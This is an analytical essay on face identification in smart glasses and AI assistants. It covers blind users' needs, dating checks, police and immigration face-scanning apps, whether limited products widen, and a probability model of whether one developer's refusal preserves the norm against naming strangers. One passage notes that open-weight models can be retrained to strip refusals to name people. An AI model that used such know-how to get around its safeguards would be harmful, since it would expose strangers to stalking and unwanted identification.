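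The same is true of prosopagnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognize faces, even those of friends and relatives. Perhaps two or three people in a hundred have it. A blog post about forgetting names, *The AI Whispered Your Name …* (2026), recommends low-tech remedies, such as relying on a companion to prompt an introduction or reading conference badges. People choose to wear a badge, everyone nearby can see it, and they take it off when they leave. An assistant could read badges aloud without analysing any faces.

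Mosen's principle of equal access supports describing faces and recognizing acquaintances, but it doesn't extend to naming strangers. A sighted passenger can see what a woman across the aisle looks like and will recognize her if they have met, but can't learn her name by looking. With a face search covering the whole web, a blind passenger would know more about her than the sighted people in the carriage.

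Equal access is harder to reconcile with privacy for faces that people remember but can't name. A sighted woman may notice that the man outside her office was also in the café yesterday, which could matter for her safety. Glasses could give a blind woman the same warning only by storing the faces of people who hadn't agreed to it. The NameTag code that Meta deleted could store unrecognized faces this way, which was one of its more alarming features.

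### Disabled people's organizations

Organizations of and for disabled people have campaigned mainly for access to smart glasses and visual descriptions. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) reports that two British charities, RNIB and Guide Dogs, warned in October 2026 that venue bans on the glasses could exclude disabled people. They urged venues to treat the glasses as a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act. In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind's *2024 Resolutions* (2024) include one on possible regulation of AI in visual interpretation.

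Some of these groups have ties to the product. RNIB promotes Meta's glasses and lets people try them at its centres. The American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* describes a programme that brings the glasses to blind veterans, and demonstrations and training supported by a Meta grant. These groups know better than most what the glasses do for their members, but they are not neutral judges of how far to trust Meta.

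Disabled users disagree about how much other people's privacy should matter. Redmond, a blind writer at the charity Vision Ireland, wrote in 2023 that some of the anger over blocked faces had become "a bit irrational" and that the privacy concerns were "not unfounded". The app had once given him someone's name without his asking. He compares the dispute to the conflict between blind people and taxi drivers, who must carry guide dogs even if they object to animals in the car. He writes that society has settled that conflict in favour of blind people, but hasn't decided whether their claim to accurate descriptions of faces outweighs the wishes of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces.

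Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer with muscular dystrophy, can't pick up a phone and uses Meta's glasses to make calls and send messages by voice. On his website, Aestumanda (2026), he writes that accessible technology "turns assistance from a constant requirement into a choice". He thinks disabled people should insist on both privacy and independence, and that safety rules should distinguish recording from the many functions that don't involve it.

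Britain's Liberal Democrats would instead restrict who can buy camera glasses. Their *Stop the SpecsOffenders*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that shops sell the glasses only to people with a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from a low-vision professional in the National Health Service. Hughes, whose disability is not visual, would apparently not qualify, and neither would most people with prosopagnosia or the veterans Bosworth described.

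The proposal to limit camera smart glasses to blind buyers is mainly about secret filming, and fewer wearers would mean less secret filming. But the proposal wouldn't limit whom the remaining wearers could identify. The British government has not adopted it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*, reports that ministers considered a blanket ban disproportionate but were looking at restricting sales to certain users.

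### Checking a date and identifying officials

Some valuable uses require naming strangers. A woman who is about to meet a man from a dating app may want to know whether he is married or has a record of violence. Face verification can catch a man who uses someone else's pictures, and Tinder has introduced video selfies for this purpose. But verification can't reveal that he has convictions under another name. To find that out from his photo, she would have to search a large gallery of faces without his agreement.

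But he can run the same search on her, and may learn her surname and where she works before she has decided whether to trust him. Services that help women check on men can also put those women at risk. Tea, an American app where women look up and discuss men they might date, became very popular in July 2025. That month, a breach exposed about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to prove who they were.

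The case for identifying officials is stronger, because people can't complain about an officer they can't name. In 2025, when many American immigration agents were wearing masks and no name tags, the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that identifies Los Angeles police officers from a photo. The site searches only official headshots released under public records law, so it can't identify a protester or a woman in a bar. Even this use of face identification, then, doesn't need a search of the whole web.

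The writer David Brin made a much broader case for shared access to surveillance in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argues that surveillance technology will spread regardless of the law, and that bans mostly stop ordinary people from using what governments and the rich will use anyway. He therefore prefers to let everyone watch, so that citizens can hold the powerful to account.

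This is a serious objection to the companies' restraint on face identification. Police already have Clearview AI, so when a large developer refuses to offer the public anything similar, officers can identify demonstrators more easily than demonstrators can identify them.

In 2008 the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that equal access to information doesn't give people equal power. If a police officer and a driver exchange names, the officer can use the driver's name to look up records and make an arrest, while the driver can do little with the officer's. The harm is also uneven among private citizens. A woman hiding from a violent former husband could be killed if he found her, and being able to look him up in return wouldn't protect her. Wealthy people can avoid much of the exposure by travelling in private cars and living behind gates.

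Brin's argument also relies on watchers knowing that others can watch them. He points out that people in restaurants rarely stare at other diners because they would be embarrassed to be caught. A secret face lookup removes that deterrent. His argument would be more convincing for a system that notified people when someone looked them up and said who it was, but no web-wide face search does this. Without such notification, his argument supports a public gallery of officials much better than it supports a gallery of everyone.

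### Do limited products widen?

Meta's May 2025 memo described releasing NameTag to attendees of a conference for the blind "before making it available to the general public", in the *New York Times*'s words, as quoted by Pixel Envy. This shows that Meta planned to widen who could use the feature, but not that it also meant to widen whose faces the feature could name.

Blind people have asked for the feature and would be good at finding its faults, which is an innocent reason to begin with them. Their support would also make the product harder to criticize. The memo's remark about launching while critics were busy suggests that Meta was thinking about tactics, but it could have had both reasons. MacRumors reports that Mark Zuckerberg wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors' and make their assistant more useful. Selling only to blind people would achieve neither aim.

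In 2016, Facebook's accessibility team was working to add face recognition to its picture descriptions, a project led by the blind engineer Matt King, according to Coresight Research's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Help People Who Are Blind* (2016). From December 2017, people using screen readers could hear which of their friends appeared in a photo, even if nobody had tagged them. Facebook never extended this feature to strangers, and dropped it when it shut down face recognition in 2021. This is the closest precedent for NameTag, and it counts against the idea that helping blind users leads inevitably to naming strangers. However, Facebook had unusually strong reasons for caution because it was facing expensive lawsuits for much of that time.

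Photo grouping has stayed limited for even longer. Picasa could match faces within a user's albums by 2010, yet Google's and Apple's photo apps still don't name strangers. Google's Nest cameras have offered familiar-face alerts since 2017 without becoming a public face search.

Many American states introduced face recognition in their driver's licence offices to catch people applying under several names. The FBI and immigration officers later had the licence photos searched for their own investigations. Drivers had posed for the photos to get a licence, and nobody asked them whether the police could use the photos too.

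There are too few cases to estimate how often limited products widen, and people remember the ones that did. A plausible reason for the difference is that the states held millions of named faces in central galleries, so a new use required little more than permission. Photo apps keep a separate small gallery for each user, so Google would have had to combine them or build a new one to name strangers. This fits Volokh's point that one step can make the next easier, and it suggests that the design of the gallery matters more than who gets the product first.

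### Which limits are hard to move

Requiring each subject's consent is probably the strongest limit, because a company can't expand its database of faces without persuading more people to join. The requirement would rule out most searches for strangers. Blind users would lose fairly little, since most of their friends and colleagues would presumably agree if asked. Consent laws also constrain large companies, even when the product is limited. For example, Amazon doesn't offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict the collection or use of biometric data.

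Companies can weaken consent by stretching what counts as agreement. A woman who leaves her Instagram account public may want people to see her paintings, and may never have considered that a man on a train could use it to learn her name. Meta would have much better evidence of consent if it asked her whether people near her could see her name, and treated no answer as a refusal.

Keeping the gallery on the user's device also helps, because the company then has no central collection to open to other customers and police can't get everyone's gallery with one demand. But SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), summarizing WIRED's findings, describes NameTag as matching faces against profiles stored on the phone without notifying the person. On-device matching protects strangers very little if the company itself can add profiles to the phone.

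If a face is represented by 512 numbers of four bytes each, it takes up about two kilobytes, and a million faces take up about two gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Meta could therefore send the face data of every public account holder in a large city to a user's phone and truthfully say that the matching happened on the device. On-device matching is a much stronger limit if only the user can add people, one at a time.

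A policy setting is the easiest limit to change. In September 2023 Be My Eyes' AI feature stopped blurring faces and began refusing any image that contained one, which made users furious. Redmond writes that the company published its statement on a Monday and the feature was describing faces again by the next day. This was good for blind users, but a company could change NameTag's scope from contacts to public accounts just as quickly. A rule about users' behaviour is also a weak limit if nobody checks that they follow it. In 2022 PimEyes told customers to search only for their own faces or those of people who had consented, but did nothing to stop them from searching for anyone else.

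Few people seem to have considered such distinctions yet. In a reader poll at the gadget site Android Authority (Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*), 14% accepted face recognition on smart glasses in general, another 14% accepted it only for people the wearer knew, and 68% rejected it outright. Only 69 readers voted, and they chose to take part, so the poll can't show how common each view is. A better survey would describe each design separately and ask whether people would agree to be in a blind friend's gallery, since many people who would reject NameTag as a whole might accept a product that names only willing friends.

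## How much one company's refusal changes when others identify faces

According to the marginal risk argument, one company's refusal to identify faces protects few people because a stalker can use PimEyes instead. A similar argument applies to norms. If police cameras, shops and rival products will get people used to face identification anyway, one developer's launch would only speed up the change, and *N*, the harm from the normalization effect, would be small.

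To estimate *N*, we have to compare the world after a launch with what would have happened without it, rather than with the present. Suppose identifying strangers would become normal in 2032 without the launch and in 2029 with it. The launch would then be responsible for the three years of harm between 2029 and 2032, but not for the harm after that.

### Police and immigration agents

The government tool most like a consumer product is Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by US immigration agents. An agent points the phone at someone's face and gets back biographical details and any order to remove them from the country. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes and that agents have scanned American citizens. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government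 databases with more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents have also used it on protesters.

Illinois and Chicago have sued over the app, alleging that agents have used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, that people can't decline a scan, and that the government keeps every image for 15 years (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*). That is about one scan for every 3,400 Americans, so very few people have been scanned.

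Police use of face identification may grow quickly. Cox obtained a document showing that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

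In London, the police mostly use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The Metropolitan Police says that more than three million faces passed the cameras in one year, and that it has made over 2,100 arrests this way since the start of 2024 (*Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). Police arrested about one in every 2,700 people who passed, and nothing happened to the rest, which might lead people to stop noticing the cameras.

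Police use of face identification is spreading across Britain. Statewatch's *England* reports that the government is paying for 50 camera vans, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one, and that the London police first used the cameras at a protest in May 2026. By November, 100 London officers were trying out handheld face identification. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, said this could turn people into "walking ID cards".

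Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the London force, said after winning a court case over the cameras that the question was "no longer whether" to use them. He also said that about 80% of Londoners supported them. But *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) describes polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. Both could be true, since someone can want the police to catch rapists and still worry that the cameras will identify the wrong person.

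Even strong support for police use would be little evidence that people think strangers may identify one another. People accept that police officers can handcuff a suspect without concluding that members of the public may handcuff each other. London's watchlist cameras also don't name people who don't match the watchlist. Mobile Fortify does name whoever is in front of the agent, but its use also shows people how it feels to be identified.

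Government use has provoked resistance too. More than 20 American jurisdictions have banned local police from using face recognition, according to the ACLU of Maine. Four senators and a coalition led by EPIC (2025) called on ICE to stop using the face recognition app Mobile Fortify.

Some of that hostility has spread to consumer products. In April 2026, more than 70 groups wrote to Meta about its smart glasses, asking it to disclose any discussions about wearables with the immigration agencies. They listed "federal agents," stalkers and scammers among the people who might misuse the glasses' facial recognition (Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*). Police use of face identification probably changes the rules for police more than it makes people accept being identified by a fellow passenger.

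### Airports and shops

American border officers compare travellers' faces with photos the government already holds. US citizens can decline, and the government deletes the photos of those who agree once it has confirmed who they are (Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*). Travellers have to show a passport anyway, so the comparison doesn't make them less anonymous.

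Shops and venues are more relevant, because people usually expect to be strangers there. In 2022 Kelly Conlon, a lawyer, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall in New York. Security guards identified her with face recognition and turned her away because her firm was suing a restaurant that belonged to the venue's owner, though she had not worked on the case.

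In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

These cases became news because people were angry about them. Ordinary use in shops attracts much less attention, and a shopper who doesn't know that a camera has checked her face can't conclude that the practice is common. Shops may therefore make face identification seem normal to their staff more than to their customers.

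### I-XRAY and the tools outsiders already have

In 2024 Caine Ardayfio and AnhPhu Nguyen, the two Harvard students who connected Meta's glasses to PimEyes, called their project I-XRAY. It identified people by name and also searched public databases for their phone numbers, home addresses and relatives. In the video, Ardayfio walks up to a stranger at a subway station, greets her by name and says he thinks they met through a community foundation. She smiles, says "Oh, yeah" and gets up to greet him.

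Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, report that the students who built I-XRAY coded it in four days, then spent a month deciding whether to publish the video. The students did not release the code. They called I-XRAY an awareness campaign and linked the video to instructions for opting out of services like PimEyes. Ardayfio, one of the students, reasoned that the tens of millions of people who now knew about these tools far outnumbered those who would misuse them.

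I-XRAY is good evidence that Meta's restraint could not keep face identification off its glasses, but weaker evidence that the restraint was pointless. Most owners of the glasses could not have written the software, and most who could would not have bothered. AI coding tools have since made such projects easier, but building one still takes more effort than using a built-in feature.

The demonstration also suggests that PimEyes had done little to change norms by then. Nguyen said that "almost nobody" they talked to beforehand had heard of it, although it had been open to the public for years. That is only an impression from conversations, but it fits the idea that a little-known service can have many customers without changing how common other people think face searches are.

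The large companies' restraint also influenced the news coverage. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* began by saying that the students had built what big technology companies "refused to release publicly" because of the dangers. Two students using the feature on the subway would hardly have been news if Meta had already been selling it.

A developer can train an open-weight model not to name people, but anyone can download the model, and a user with modest skills can retrain it to remove the refusal. Some models rarely refuse in the first place. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had a 0.5% refusal rate in *MultiPriv*.

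A model without refusals still needs a gallery of known faces to name most strangers, and copying the model doesn't provide one. Free face encoders have been available for years, but few organizations have a gallery of billions of faces. Open-weight models therefore make it easy to build a tool that recognizes a few hundred colleagues or classmates, but they add much less to what PimEyes can already do with strangers. They also spread without a launch that would lead the public to think naming strangers had become normal.

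### The chance that one refusal is decisive

If one company refused to offer face identification, the other large developers would probably do the most to normalize it, because their products would be as widely used and heavily publicized as that company's own. A simple model shows how much the effect of one company's refusal depends on them.

Suppose there are five large developers, and the norm against naming strangers ends as soon as any one of them launches face identification. One company refuses, and each of the other four launches with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The refusal preserves the norm only if none of the other four launches, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁴. That is about 66% if *p* is 10%, and about 13% if *p* is 40%.

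So whether refusing is futile depends on what the other companies will do, and fairly small differences in *p* matter a lot. If losing the norm would do enormous harm, even a 13% chance of preventing it could be worth giving up a useful feature, just as people insure against unlikely fires.

The norm could also end for reasons unrelated to the five developers, such as a startup's product or a change in the law. If there is a 30% chance of that, the two figures fall to 46% and 9%.

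The developers also differ in how likely they are to launch. Meta has written code for NameTag and, Horne notes, describes itself as still exploring the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta has a 60% chance of launching and the other four have 5% each. If one of those four refuses, its refusal would be decisive only about 34% of the time, because Meta would probably launch anyway. If Meta refuses, its refusal would be decisive about 81% of the time, so Meta has the weakest case for saying that its refusal would change nothing.

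The norm might also hold after one launch if people treated the first product as an exception and changed their minds only when a second company followed. A refusal would then be decisive if exactly one of the other four companies launched, which has probability 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

| Chance that each other developer launches | Refusal decisive if one launch is enough | Refusal decisive if it takes two |
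|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 29% |
| 20% | 41% | 41% |
| 40% | 13% | 35% |

If it takes two launches to make face identification a standard feature, one company's refusal matters more when each of the others has a 40% chance of launching than when each has a 10% chance. A developer that sees one rival about to launch may therefore have more reason to hold back, because its own launch could be the one that makes the feature standard.

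### Copying, going first and buying time

The model treats the developers' decisions as independent, but they probably aren't, because the developers watch the same court cases, read the same polls and worry about the same journalists. Suppose the public mood is equally likely to be hostile or tolerant. None of the other four will launch if it is hostile, and each will launch with probability 80% if it is tolerant. Each still has a 40% chance of launching overall, but the chance that all four hold back rises from 13% to about 50%.

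Companies also copy one another directly, so one company's public refusal could make the others more cautious, just as a successful launch could embolden them. If a refusal lowered each of the other four companies' chance of launching from 40% to 30%, the chance that none of them launched would rise from 13% to 24%. Nobody has measured the size of this influence. Meta wrote the NameTag code while its rivals were holding back, so their example clearly wasn't enough by itself to stop Meta from developing it.

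The first company to launch may affect norms more than later ones, because it gets most of the publicity and shows the others what they can get away with. It also sets people's expectations, so a first product that requires consent could make later, broader ones look worse. This gives a cautious company some reason to launch a limited product before a careless rival launches a broad one. But a company can always tell itself that its rivals are more careless, and it may later expand its limited product.

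One company's refusal can delay the first launch of face identification even if another company eventually launches it. If each of the other four companies has a 10% chance of launching in any given year, the chance that at least one does is about 34% a year, and the refusal delays the first launch by about three years on average. If each has a 40% chance, the average delay is little more than a year.

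The value of the time gained by a company's refusal depends on whether lawmakers use it. The European Union adopted its ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping in 2024, while the large developers were still declining to offer face identification, so the ban did not threaten a popular product. In the United States, Microsoft said in 2020 that it would wait for a national law before selling face recognition to the police, and more than six years later Congress has not passed one.

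Britain is preparing a Police Reform Bill that would set out when police may use face recognition and create a regulator to oversee it, according to Statewatch. If AI developers delayed offering face identification, that would have little effect on the bill, which is about law enforcement.

Holding a product back also gives lawmakers time to regulate it, but a company can waste that time by lobbying against the rules. The delay then mostly benefits the company. The April letter asked Meta to stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent before companies collect biometric data.

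### Leaving the field to less accountable companies

Refusing could be harmful as well as ineffective. If the large developers stay out, people who want to identify strangers will go to PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID or something worse. A large developer could limit how many faces each user looks up, investigate complaints, block users with a history of stalking and tell people when someone has searched for them. Regulators could fine it and actually collect the money, as Texas did from Meta. Brad Smith of Microsoft similarly warned in 2020 that responsible companies might cede the market.

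Whether replacing PimEyes with a safer mainstream product would reduce harm depends on both the risk per search and the number of searches. Suppose the product replaced PimEyes completely, and each search was only a tenth as likely to hurt someone. It would still do more harm in total if people ran more than ten times as many searches. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could easily exceed that, since its main advantage over PimEyes is that people already have it open.

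Large developers are more accountable because laws such as the GDPR and the Illinois biometric act can be enforced against them, and those laws forbid most searches for people who haven't consented. A developer that obeyed them everywhere could offer searches only for people who had consented, so someone who wanted to identify a woman in a bar would still go to PimEyes. To take PimEyes's customers, the developer would have to offer searches for people who haven't consented, which is what makes PimEyes objectionable.

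The argument is strongest where the law permits broad face searches and small services are already very popular. If most people in a country routinely used an unaccountable face search, a supervised alternative might reduce harm there, and little of the norm against identifying strangers would be left for a refusal to protect.

The small services do have some limits. Henkel and Kremer report that PimEyes has blocked access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, out of concern that governments could use the service against dissidents. But nobody outside PimEyes can make it keep that policy.

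### Keeping a standard that others can point to

Defenders of refusal reply that a company that won't identify faces gives legislators, courts and journalists an example to cite. Privacy groups cited the leading companies' practice this way in the 2015 talks, as did 404 Media in 2024. A legislator who wants to ban searches for strangers can point to a successful assistant that doesn't offer them, which makes it harder for the industry to claim that a ban would destroy its products. In court, a lawyer could cite the refusal as evidence that reasonable companies consider identifying strangers harmful.

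This reply also depends on consequences, and it is weaker if every other company has launched face identification. A judge deciding whether a technology is in general use would care that four assistants offered it, not that a fifth declined. But a lone holdout may have more influence than its market share suggests. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group only about a quarter as often. Whether to offer face identification may not have a correct answer, as the line question did, but the result suggests that people find it easier to object when they are not the only one.

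The standard is also clearer if the company explains its refusal. If an assistant says only that it can't help with a photo, people have to guess whether the developer objects to naming strangers, fears a lawsuit or has a weak model. A published commitment with reasons would give others more to cite, and would embarrass the company more if it reversed its position.

### Taking part in a wrong

A company might refuse to launch face identification even if it were certain that its rivals would launch it and that its refusal would change nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he turns the job down, a more zealous chemist will take it and push the work further. Accepting would lead to better results, but Williams thought results weren't all that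 mattered, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

On this view, a developer that thinks it wrong to name strangers without their consent should not do it merely because others will. This holds whatever the probabilities in the model are, and whether or not PimEyes is less accountable. Similarly, we would not think much better of a burglar for saying that someone else would have robbed the house anyway.

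The argument from complicity depends on a separate reason to think that naming strangers is wrong, such as Nissenbaum's account of the woman on the train whose name reaches someone she never meant to give it to. It will not persuade someone who thinks that anyone may use a name posted on a public web page. It also gives no reason to refuse a product that names only willing friends, since that wrongs nobody. And most people who accept principles against complicity think that bad enough consequences can override them, so a developer would still have to consider a blind woman who wants to know whether the man outside her office has followed her.

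Complicity is also a separate objection from normalization. It would count against a launch even if *N* were zero, so evidence that norms would change anyway doesn't weaken it. Accepting the objection gives no reason to believe a launch would change norms.

The belief that others will launch face identification anyway can also help make it happen. If each of the five developers sees no point in refusing because it expects the rest to launch, all five will launch, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. Their predictions about each other would be correct, even though the outcome was avoidable. Companies can prevent this by each committing to refuse as long as the others do, though competition law may restrict such agreements, or by supporting a law that binds them all.
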